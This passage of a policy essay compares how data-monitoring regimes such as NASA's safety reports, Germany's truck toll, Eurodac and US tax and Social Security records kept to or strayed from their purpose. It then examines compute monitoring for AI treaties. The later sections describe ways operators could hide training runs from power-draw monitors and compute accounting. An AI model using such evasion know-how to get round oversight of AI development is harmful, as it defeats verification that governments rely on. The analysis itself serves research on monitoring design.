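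But the calculation assumes that NASA would know of every breach, and NASA is the only source for the claim. NASA's record is still better evidence than the lack of proven leaks from nuclear inspections. A breach would be easier to notice, since a pilot who lost his licence because of his own report would know about it and probably hire a lawyer.

The promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes such as hijacking and drug running. NASA's staff check reports for these before removing any names. According to an FAA circular, they promptly refer information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. They also pass on information about accidents, along with the reporter's identity. NASA advises people not to send such reports.

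NASA probably loses little information through these exceptions, since few smugglers would have reported themselves anyway and investigators can study the wreckage after an accident. But because NASA never promised to keep a murderer's report secret, the two million reports without a breach do not show whether the promise of secrecy would hold up in a murder investigation.

### Cockpit voice recorders

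Pilots can choose not to write a report, but they have much less control over a cockpit voice recorder, which records everything the crew say for investigators to hear after a crash. When governments began to require recorders in the 1960s, pilots' unions feared that airlines would use them to spy on crews. The unions came to accept them on the understanding that they were for investigating accidents. Early models kept only the last 30 minutes, and crews could erase the tape after a safe landing.

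Crews still had some bargaining power because they could strike, talk less in the cockpit or pull the recorder's circuit breaker. All of these are harder than leaving a form blank, so legal limits matter more here.

In the United States, the limits are firmest against the regulator. The FAA may not use a cockpit voice recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, may not release the sound, but it publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. Investigators repeatedly lost evidence because recorders kept only two hours of sound, so in 2024 Congress required airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours. The same law restated the recorders' purpose by barring the FAA and employers from using the recordings to discipline crews.

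The limits on using cockpit recordings are weaker in court. In a lawsuit after a crash, a judge can listen to the recording in private and give it to the parties if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict who else may hear it. In 2006, prosecutors played the cockpit recording from United Airlines Flight 93, which was hijacked on 11 September 2001, to the jury deciding whether to sentence the conspirator Zacarias Moussaoui to death.

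International rules require governments to reserve recordings for accident investigation unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. National courts have weighed the two differently.

After a 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand killed four people, police demanded the cockpit voice recording to investigate the crew. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1997 that they could get it with a warrant. Pilots reportedly disabled recorders on other aircraft in protest, and in 1999 parliament gave recordings stronger protection. The captain was tried for manslaughter and acquitted in 2001.

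In 2015 a Scottish court ordered accident investigators to give prosecutors the recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland in 2013, killing four people. The pilots' union had opposed the order. In 2016 the High Court in London ruled on a similar request from police investigating the Shoreham air show crash, in which a jet had killed eleven people on the ground. The court gave police the film from cockpit cameras but refused them the pilot's statements to accident investigators. It reasoned that witnesses would be less candid in future if such statements reached the police, a concern that does not apply to film.

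Confidentiality broke down fastest after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. Within two days, details from the voice recorder had leaked to the press and a French prosecutor had described the recording at a news conference. Few people outside aviation objected. The co-pilot was dead, and the public badly wanted to know whether the crash was deliberate.

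### Germany's truck toll

Germany has charged heavy trucks for using its motorways since January 2005. In most trucks, a device works out the truck's position by satellite and reports the journey over the mobile phone network to the operator, Toll Collect. The operator's records include the route, place, time and licence plate, and roadside checks can add a picture of the truck and the driver's name.

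Hauliers have to use the roads to earn a living, so they have to pay the toll even if they dislike how the data is used. If the police used the data to trace a murderer, Toll Collect, the operator, would lose few, if any, customers. It therefore has no commercial reason to refuse the police, and the data's protection depends on a legal bar.

Germany's original toll law of 2002 allowed officials to use the data only for collecting and checking the toll. In August 2003, more than a year before the toll began, a local court in Gummersbach read this limit narrowly and ordered the seizure of the system's data after someone stole a container truck fitted with a toll device. The federal data protection commissioner then asked parliament to clarify the law, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence forbidding any "transfer, use or seizure" of the data under other laws. This history comes from *Zulässigkeit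 der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* ("Whether toll-system data may be used for criminal prosecution"), a 2005 paper by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

On 17 November 2005, soon after the wording changed, two trucks ran over a parking attendant at a truck stop, and he died shortly afterwards. The police suspected the drivers of two similar trucks with Dutch plates, but had still not identified them almost a year later. The toll records might have shown which Dutch trucks had been on the motorway nearby, but under the new wording investigators could not look at them.

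The interior minister announced a bill to lift the restriction. In its protest *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* ("The government wants the transparent driver"), the civil liberties group Humanistische Union claims that parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the data stayed closed. The data protection office of Schleswig-Holstein, a northern state, warned that a search would expose everyone the system had recorded as well as the offender. It also feared that a first exception would lead to others until nothing remained of the rule.

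The research service was less supportive of the bar. It pointed out that the state has a constitutional duty to prosecute crimes, and thought the bar might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only way to solve a murder. The press reports about the parking attendant did not show that this was true in that case. But the service suggested that parliament consider replacing the absolute rule with the exceptions in general data protection law, which allow the use of personal data to prosecute crimes.

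In July 2006 a murdered 18-year-old schoolgirl was found beside a motorway car park in Kassel. The evidence pointed to a truck driver. That October, in *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke* (2006) ("Use of truck toll data for police searches"), the federal government (Bundesregierung) supported opening truck toll data to prosecutors, and perhaps also to police trying to prevent danger. It had not yet decided which crimes would be serious enough to justify access.

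The government cited both killings, but the Kassel case gives its argument only limited support because police solved it without toll data. They linked the murder to earlier ones through DNA, published an artist's impression of the suspect and arrested a driver on 31 August, less than eight weeks after the discovery. Toll data might have helped them solve the case sooner, as the authorities claimed.

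The plan did not become law. The demand returned when a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways between 2008 and 2013. Federal police could not get the toll data, so they put up their own plate readers along the motorways and caught him. The readers also recorded the plates of other passing drivers, including people in cars who had never paid a truck toll. The interior minister proposed opening the toll data during coalition talks in autumn 2013, but the Social Democrats objected and the data stayed closed.

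Another murder case gave supporters of access a better argument. Austrian toll data helped police identify a truck driver who had killed a student in Austria in 2014 and a jogger in the German town of Endingen in 2016. Politicians in Baden-Württemberg, where Endingen lies, then called for German investigators to have similar access, but the investigators did not get it.

### The toll law in 2026

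The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023) ("Draft third act amending toll legislation") still described the use of toll data for other purposes as limited to anonymised data. The bill also included an agreed second use that would give police no names. Officials could use some records in pseudonymised form, with a code in place of the identity, for statistics that help to manage traffic and make roads safer, such as how full truck parking areas were. They would have to delete or anonymise most of these records within 120 days.

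The toll's scope has expanded more than its purpose. The same bill extended the charge to trucks above 3.5 tonnes from July 2024, with an exemption for tradespeople. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) ("Fourth act amending toll legislation"), in force since December 2025, now lets inspectors at roadside checks see every change in a satellite-based toll device's operating state over the previous ten hours, with the time and place of each. The act does not give the police access to any of this data.

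In July 2026 a German haulage association was lobbying to open toll data for checks on cabotage, the carriage of goods within one country by a haulier from another, which European rules restrict. This is according to *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026) ("Closing the road-funding cycle"), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists. The request suggests that the data was still closed, and that the people under surveillance do not always want it to stay closed, since German hauliers would gain if inspectors used the records against their foreign competitors.

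### Which restraint would survive a shocking crime

Germany's ban on police use of truck toll data has survived several shocking crimes, although the people who run the system do not depend on truckers' goodwill. A monitoring regime can therefore stay narrow without depending on cooperation. But in most of these cases police found the killer by other means, so German politicians have rarely had to defend the ban while a murderer was free and the toll data was the only lead. A parliamentary majority could also repeal the ban by ordinary law, subject to the constitutional court. Police might then gain access to records of journeys made years earlier, because the law allows the operator and inspectors to keep some records for three to six years.

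NASA's reporting system would probably survive such a crime more easily, partly because its founders chose not to protect pilots who reported crimes. A pilot who confessed to smuggling could expect NASA to send his name to the Justice Department, so a prosecutor would have little need to change the rules. If Congress nevertheless opened the system to punish ordinary mistakes, investigators would find no names in old reports, and pilots would stop sending new ones. The FAA would notice within months and could ask Congress to reverse the change. German politicians would face no similar pressure to close the toll data again, because truck operators would keep paying the toll whatever the police did with the data.

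## Do these features explain why the regimes stayed narrow?

Germany's truck toll and NASA's reporting system both have clean records, although only NASA's depends on volunteers. It is tempting to collect the features of such regimes and treat them as a recipe. The argument would go like this:

1. The regimes stayed narrow.
2. They share certain features.
3. Those features kept them narrow.
4. A new regime with the same features would stay narrow too.

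Studying only regimes with good reputations is not enough to test this argument, because it doesn't show how often the same features fail. Three databases had several of these features and still expanded beyond their original purposes.

### Eurodac

The European Union created Eurodac in 2000 to help decide which member country must examine an asylum claim, often the one the applicant entered first. When someone applied in Germany, for example, officials sent the person's fingerprints to a central computer, which showed whether another member country had already registered them. An applicant's file held the fingerprints, the person's sex, a reference number, and the place and date of the application, but no name. The system deleted the file automatically after ten years. EU law limited Eurodac to asylum cases, and no government could change that law alone.

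In 2009 the European Commission proposed letting the police search the fingerprints. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that nobody had shown a need for it. The 2013 revision nevertheless gave access to national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, for terrorism and other serious crimes, provided they had first searched the ordinary police databases. A 2024 revision, which applies from June 2026, added names, facial images and copies of identity documents. It also lowered the minimum age from 14 to six and made controlling irregular migration one of the system's purposes.

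Lawmakers debated both revisions openly and agreed to the second uses, though asylum seekers had no part in that decision. Even so, if an official had told an applicant in 2003 that the fingerprints would be used only to handle asylum claims, that assurance would have become false within a decade or so.

Eurodac held very little about each person, but fingerprints are among the most useful data police can have, because they may match a print left at a crime scene years later. Shared ownership did not help much to keep its use narrow either, because every member government has a police force that stood to gain from access. Requiring governments to decide jointly blocks a new use only if enough of them expect to lose from it.

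### Tax records and immigration enforcement

After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. The law, section 6103 of the tax code, includes an exception that lets investigators of non-tax crimes obtain a person's address if they make a valid request.

In 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) taxpayers' addresses, and the acting IRS commissioner resigned over the deal. ICE asked about as many as 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to provide an address for each taxpayer it asked about, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postal code, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court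 rules*. The IRS handed over 47,289 records, just under 4% of the number requested, before a federal judge blocked the policy in November 2025.

In February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the data for enforcement. The same month, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the sharing in a separate case because section 6103 allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to valid requests, as FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports. On 8 September, three judges of the same court upheld the block from November. They found the procedure "likely contrary to law", partly because it reviewed millions of records automatically without checking each request, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. The appeals rulings are compatible, since Congress had allowed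 disclosures for individual investigations and the IRS tried to use that permission for 1.28 million people.

So the law worked, but only after ICE had received the addresses. The appeals court wrote that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy". The IRS also relies on people, including immigrants without legal status, to declare their income, but the risk that they would stop filing did not prevent the deal.

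### Social Security records and SAVE

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 so benefit offices could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for aid. For nearly four decades, officials generally looked up one person at a time by immigration number, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). They could not search by Social Security number, and the system usually could not confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States.

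In 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans. States could now submit their whole voter rolls at once. Homeland Security passes each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number to the Social Security Administration, which replies with a true or false for each item and a yes or no on citizenship.

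These replies look a little like the output of an information barrier, but SAVE also collects data. If a state has only part of a voter's Social Security number and the Administration finds a match, the Administration sends Homeland Security the full number to keep. ProPublica found that SAVE stores both the voter details that states upload and the results. The May 2025 agreement behind the merger does not bar Homeland Security from using Social Security data for immigration enforcement. According to NHPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026), SAVE had checked more than 60 million voters by April 2026 and flagged 21,000 as potential noncitizens, some of them wrongly.

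The executive order was public, but Homeland Security didn't publish its formal notice of the changed system until October 2025, after tens of millions of checks. People with reasons to object had little chance to do so beforehand, which makes this change closer to function creep than the Eurodac revisions were.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside that notice and ruled the new system unlawful under the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on administrative procedure. A federal judge in Florida then ordered Homeland Security to restore the new features for four states under a settlement, according to *Here We Go Again* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 not to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late.

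The Supreme Court suspended it three weeks later, by 6 to 3. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*, the majority wrote that the challengers' claims "likely lack merit". The suspension lasts only through the appeal and any Supreme Court review, so no court has finally decided whether the merger was legal.

Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* explains that the Supreme Court majority relied on a 1996 immigration law. In 1999 the Office of Legal Counsel had examined the same law and concluded that it did not lift the secrecy of the census. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1999 opinion was government advice about a different clause, and the Supreme Court was deciding an emergency request without full argument. Still, it suggests that Title 13's blunt wording offers some protection. Title 13 also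 lacks the gap that Gregory Katsas, who dissented in the appeals court, saw in the confidentiality provision for Social Security. He argued that the provision dates from 1990 and does not cover records kept under older laws.

### The cases side by side

The table compares fifteen regimes, with the census split into two periods. "Narrow data" means a regime records few kinds of fact, however useful those facts may be to others. A question mark means the evidence is missing or disputed.

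| Regime | Narrow data | Legal bar | Technical scoping | Shared ownership | Needs cooperation | End date | Pressure met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Strong | Purpose kept, reach grew; leaks alleged (?) |
| US census answers, 1942–47 | No | Lifted | No | No | Yes | No | Strong | Opened |
| US census answers since 1947 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Strong | No proven release of individual answers |
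| Warhead information barrier | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None | Never used to verify a stockpile |
| Chemical factory inspections | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No known creep (?) |
| Test-ban sensor network | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Agreed second uses |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1991–98 | No | ? | No | Partly | Partly | No | Strong | Used for military intelligence (extent ?) |
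| INF missile inspections | Partly (?) | ? | ? | Partly | Yes | Yes | ? | Ended on schedule |
| NASA safety reports | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Weak (?) | No breach, according to NASA |
| German truck toll | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Strong | Closed to police |
| Singapore's contact-tracing app | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | ? | Strong | Opened to police |
| Apple–Google contact tracing | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Some | Stayed narrow (?) |
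| Danish police DNA database | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Strong | Crept |
| Eurodac | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Strong | Opened to police, then widened |
| US tax records | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Strong | 47,289 records shared, then blocked |
| US Social Security records | No | Yes (?) | No | No | No | No | Strong | Merged into SAVE; appeal pending (?) |

The regime kept its purpose in only three of the ten rows that show strong pressure: nuclear safeguards, the census since 1947 and the truck toll. The census is a qualified case, because its forms stayed secret but its tables served other purposes. Because the table includes several failures chosen for having failed, three in ten is not an estimate of how often regimes withstand pressure. But it is enough to refute the claim that regimes with these features simply stay narrow.

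Nor do the three survivors have much in common. Nuclear safeguards have an international staff and need governments to open their gates. The toll has neither, and the census has only the need for cooperation. All three do have an explicit legal bar, but so did Eurodac, and so did the tax records. Statistics can't sort this out, because six features that are each either present or absent allow

$$2^6 = 64$$

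combinations, and sixteen rows can cover at most a quarter of them.

### Other explanations

Perhaps some regimes stayed narrow because nobody else wanted their data. This fits the gram weights in nuclear ledgers, but not census forms or toll records, which police and other agencies asked for repeatedly.

The regimes may also have stayed narrow because the people or governments they monitored were powerful enough to resist. By contrast, the Japanese immigrants whom officials had in mind in 1942 could not vote, and neither could the asylum seekers in Eurodac or most of the people whose addresses ICE wanted in 2025. American manufacturers are an exception, since they had plenty of influence and still lost the secrecy of their census forms during the war. But the pattern is strong enough that a regime's record with well-organised subjects is a poor guide to how it would treat weak ones.

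A lack of crises explains less about why the regimes stayed narrow. The census secrecy rule fell after Pearl Harbor, but a president's priority was enough to bring about the tax deal and the SAVE merger without an attack or declaration of war. The toll rule survived public outrage over several murders.

The remaining possibility is that officials found an easier database to use. The German police who put up their own plate readers had first tried to get the toll data, so the bar on police access partly explains why that data stayed within its original purpose. It is much harder to tell whether anyone tried to get American census answers.

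### The list of October 2026

In October 2026 the US Justice Department demanded that California set aside the ballots of more than 20,000 alleged noncitizens until they proved their citizenship. The department had filed 31 lawsuits for full copies of states' voter rolls, which it also planned to share with Homeland Security. CBS News' *Justice Department sues California* reports that the department had lost 26 of these suits, won none, and resorted to publicly available voter lists. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a judge in Washington also struck down the department's policy of collecting the full rolls to check them against immigration databases.

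The Justice Department says Homeland Security compiled the names. According to court filings cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Feds tease new 'batch' of noncitizen California voters* (2026), officials bought California's voter registration data, compared it with commercial and law enforcement data sets, and removed dead people.

The list seems to have been of poor quality. Los Angeles County staff checked 200 of the registrations and found that 112 were cancelled or inactive. Of the people whose records gave a usable birthplace, 38.9% had reported being born in the United States. Boston 25 News' *More than 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* reports that two analysts from the University of California, Los Angeles, working for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the list, could not find 8,880 of its 20,930 names in the state's current voter file. Both the county and the plaintiffs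 were in a legal dispute with the government, and the Justice Department stands by the list. ABC News' *Justice Department urges sanctions for database analysis* (2026) reports that the department also suggested a judge consider contempt charges over the analysis, because he had released the names for a narrower purpose. A federal judge in California rejected the demand to separate the ballots, and two appeals judges agreed with him.

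Prosecutors would probably have preferred the data set that the Census Bureau used for its August count of alleged noncitizen voters. The officials' accounts of the October list don't mention the Bureau. Homeland Security had put forward its own first figure, up to 190,832 registered noncitizens, in July, before the Bureau published anything.

Title 13 may have prevented Homeland Security from getting names from the U.S. Census Bureau, but the department had little reason to ask for them. The Bureau lists ICE and the citizenship agency, both part of Homeland Security, among the suppliers of its records, so the department already had the immigration records. It could also buy a voter file.

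An easier source makes a clean record much weaker evidence. In the invented example of a police force pressing for access, useless bars gave way nine times in ten and working bars twice in ten, so a clean record multiplied the odds that a bar worked by 8. Suppose that two thirds of the people who want the data now go elsewhere. Each chance of failure falls to a third, and the factor becomes

$$\frac{1 - 0.2/3}{1 - 0.9/3} = \frac{0.933}{0.7} \approx 1.3$$

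A ban on using one database may still protect the people in it, even if officials turn to another database instead. But officials may then rely on worse data about those people, as happened to citizens registered to vote in California.

### Ranking the features

Since the regimes differ in so many ways, the fairest evidence comes from cases in which most things stayed the same and one feature changed. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. There are about six such comparisons among the cases here, and they support the features in roughly this order:

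1. **Legal bar.** Three comparisons support it, more than any other feature has: the census with and without its secrecy rule in the 1940s, the Census Bureau against the Bureau of Mines in the 1950s, and the German toll data before and after parliament tightened the wording in 2004. Eurodac shows the weakness, since lawmakers can change the rule.
2. **Technical scoping.** Singapore's police could demand contact data that the Apple–Google design never gave to health authorities elsewhere. This is only one comparison, but the mechanism is easy to believe. It ranks below the legal bar because few determined opponents have tested it.
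3. **Need for cooperation.** The fear that people would refuse to answer helped keep the census closed before the 1940 count, but not two years later. Cooperation thus seems to protect data mainly until people have handed it over. It did little for the Bureau of Mines or the tax agency, although both needed people to report honestly.
4. **Shared ownership.** No spying scandal is known from the second UN inspectorate in Iraq, which borrowed fewer staff, but it worked there for only four months. Eurodac counts against this feature.
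5. **End date.** The INF inspections ended as planned, but nobody knows whether either government had wanted to use them for something else. There is no comparison to go on.
6. **Narrow data.** The Danish DNA database and Eurodac both held little about each person, and both widened. Data that is useless to outsiders is safe, but few kinds of data are useless to everyone.

Two of the six comparisons come from the same episode in the history of the census, and three are American. One or two new cases could easily change the middle of the list. The list also unfairly favors the legal bar, because requests and refusals leave written records, whereas nobody requests data that an instrument never recorded.

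Whether a new regime could copy these features depends on why the old regimes had them. American manufacturers got legal secrecy for their census answers in 1909, twenty years before ordinary people did. West Germany and Japan objected to the terms of nuclear inspection before they agreed to it. If the influence that won such rules also kept them in place, copying the wording will give less protection to people without influence.

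The truck toll's rule shielded the Dutch drivers whom German police wanted to trace after the parking attendant's death, even though most of them presumably had no vote in Germany. German hauliers used the same motorways under the same rule, so parliament could not easily expose the foreigners without exposing its own voters. A common rule does not guarantee protection, however, since the 1942 repeal exposed everyone's census answers to find one small minority.

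## What data compute monitoring would need

Nuclear inspectors do most of their accounting with weights, isotopes, dates and places. Compute monitoring might also work with such mundane data, depending on the rule it has to check. If a treaty capped the number of AI chips a country may own, the monitor would need little more than a list of chips. But checking a ban on training models with certain biological data would require someone to inspect developers' training data.

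Under the proposals, monitors would collect four kinds of information: where the chips are and who owns them, how much computing the chips did, what kind of work it was, and what a particular run contained. Two overviews cover most of these proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon governments could use each verification mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organizes the mechanisms in a framework adapted from the IAEA's, in which the monitor checks that declarations are correct and complete. The second is a working paper, and engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the tools it describes.

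### Where the chips are

A register would record the owner and location of each AI chip, and inspectors would check it by counting chips in data centres. Scher and Thiergart think governments willing to do this could start within a year. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could track new chips from manufacture. The millions already in use would be harder to find, because nobody has tracked them centrally.

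Such a register could verify a cap on the computing power that a country or company owns. This is about as close as compute monitoring gets to nuclear material accounting. Baker and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't depend on what the chips do, so the monitor could ignore their use and concentrate on finding undeclared data centres.

The register would still expose how much capacity each company has and where. A trade ministry could use it to look for smuggled chips, and an air force could use the addresses to choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider the military risk manageable, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both could have retaliated after an attack, so a small country with one large data centre would be taking a bigger risk than they did.

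### How much computing they did

To calculate how much computing a group of chips did, a monitor needs their number, their top speed, how much of that speed they used, and for how long. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second and that run at 40% of capacity for 90 days:

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

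The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If these chips were training one such model, the training would take about three times that much compute.

But the total doesn't show what they trained, or whether they trained anything. They could have trained 31 smaller models with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each, run climate simulations, or spent the whole time answering users. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs roughly 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to write one word fragment, so the same total would be enough for about 220 trillion fragments. A total by itself can only verify an upper limit on the size of a training run. If a data centre did less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, it cannot have completed a run of that size on its own that year.

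Even the total is hard to calculate, because it depends on the 40% figure for chip use. Baker and colleagues find no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is calculating, and report that use can vary from below 1% of capacity to around 90%. A monitor who knew only that the 10,000 chips had been switched on for 90 days could not tell whether they had done 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

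Compute accounting is a way around this. Much as material accountancy compares books with measured plutonium, it compares the computing that took place with the amount that the declared work should have needed. In the version that is easiest to follow, the monitor counts hours of chip time. Over 90 days, the 10,000 chips have 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares a training run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the European line, and the monitor has confirmed that the run took place. One chip can do at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour. If the monitor assumes that an efficient run uses half of that, the run explains

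$$\frac{9 \times 10^{24}}{3.6 \times 10^{18} \times 0.5} = 5\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

Suppose verified work for customers explains another 14.6 million hours. That leaves 2 million hours unexplained, in which the chips could have done 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is too little for a secret run above the line, but it would be enough to continue training the declared model in secret and bring its total to 1.26 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Baker and colleagues note that small violations of different kinds can add up in this way, and suggest lowering the monitor's thresholds to leave a buffer.

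An honest operator could also look guilty. If its chips ran at only 40% of top speed instead of the 50% the monitor assumed, the declared run would take 6.25 million hours, and 1.25 million of them would seem unexplained. The monitor could use a more realistic estimate or help the operator run its chips more efficiently. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on paper might take 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in practice. A cheating operator could falsely attribute undeclared computing to these repeated calculations.

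As with plutonium, the same percentage error is more serious when the total is larger. A country with a million of these chips, running at 40% utilization, would do 3.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If the accounts were accurate to 1%, the error could hide three runs at the European line.

The secrets at stake are mainly commercial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal in which cloud companies, which rent out chips, would add up each customer's chip-hours and give warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The paper notes that they could do this without access to the customer's data or code. They already have the figures because they bill by the chip-hour. A rival that obtained these figures would learn how much a company was spending and when it had stepped up its work.

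### What kind of work it was

Some proposed treaties would restrict large training runs but allow inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that such a treaty requires a way to tell the two apart. This is hard to do from a single chip, because both consist of basic arithmetic. It may be easier across a whole building, because in the usual kind of large training run, thousands of chips calculate, exchange their results and start again together, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm.

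In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm with a simulated power meter that took at least two readings a second. When the operator claimed to be doing inference and made no effort to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only wildly varying the amount of work in each round succeeded. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to large models, hiding the 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would take between 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 11.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

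These results are encouraging, but no real data centre has yet tried to disguise its workloads from the meter. Tests on hardware are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements from an NVIDIA H200, one model of AI chip. An operator hiding AI training could also declare it as other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, instead of inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power readings alone cannot distinguish such work from AI training.

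Governments could instead make large training runs impractical on some chips. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the updates that thousands of chips must exchange when they train together. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without needing to see any code. But the limits might also block legitimate work with images or video, and better methods of training on scattered chips could get around them.

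Records of what kind of work the chips do would reveal when a company started training a model, how long the training ran, and whether the company abandoned it partway. A competitor could use that to guess a release date. Making the records more reliable may also require more intrusive inspection at the start. In one of Scher and Thiergart's schemes, an inspector reads the code while recording the chips' power draw, and afterwards monitors only the power draw to check that it still matches. Whenever the operator changes its work substantially, the inspector has to read the code again.

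### What a run contained

Many of the rules people most want concern the model itself. A treaty might require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, or forbid training on data about dangerous viruses. To check compliance, a monitor needs access to the model, the data or the code, even if a machine does the reading and reports only the result.

One proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), delays this for as long as possible. A device on a data centre's outside connection would record hashes of all data going in or out. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, which can later confirm that somebody has produced the same data without revealing it. If the monitor asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. The paper presents this as a way to rule out undeclared computing.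 It does not address which work a treaty should allow or whether the declared work complies.

Compute accounting needs some way to check that a declared training run really happened, because an operator could otherwise invent a run to account for chip-hours used for something else. The monitor could check by repeating parts of the run. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, together with the data and settings. The monitor would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches in a data centre that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. It could also use these records to check what data went into the model or how the finished model performs in a safety test.

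The record would contain an AI company's most valuable secrets, including the finished model, which a thief could use without paying for its training. If the monitor also checked inference, it would need users' prompts, which Baker and colleagues warn could include medical data or classified intelligence.

Scher and Thiergart give these rough estimates for some of the main building blocks:

| Building block | What the monitor has to see | Feasibility | Time to develop |
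|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Chips and their identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections | Network equipment | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Total use and verified declarations | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Matching power draw to known work | Code at first, then power readings | High | Under 2 years |
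| Re-running parts of a run | Model, data, code and settings | Medium | 1 to 5 years |

They add that giving inspectors more access can often replace technology. Inspectors could read the code today, whereas methods of checking it while keeping it secret may take years to develop. A government in a hurry would therefore be tempted to start with the most intrusive kind of monitoring.

### How chips differ from plutonium

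High-end chips are easier to account for than most other things AI developers need, because they are fairly specialised and fill whole buildings. Electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up hardly any space. Scher and Thiergart think governments that wanted to track the chips would have to take them about as seriously as nuclear material.

But chips are general-purpose machines. Inspectors can calculate the maximum number of bombs a country could make from its plutonium, while a count of its chips would show only how much computing it could do, and most of that might be medical research or customer service.

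Physics sets roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a model of a given ability. A regime would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, and monitor ever smaller data centres, to keep detecting models that pose the same danger.

Another difference is that inspectors who doubt a nuclear ledger can measure the plutonium again, but a finished calculation leaves nothing to measure. The monitor therefore has to record the calculation as it happens or make the operator keep enough data to repeat it. These archives would reveal far more than a list of plutonium weights, and cost would not limit their size. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from inference would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, keeping a small random sample, or leaving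 large customers to store their own.

Finally, nuclear inspectors can tell whether material is suitable for a bomb by measuring its isotopes. The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether the model is dangerous in the same way, because two models can take the same number of FLOP to train, and one may help people make a virus while the other refuses.

### The Hugging Face break-in

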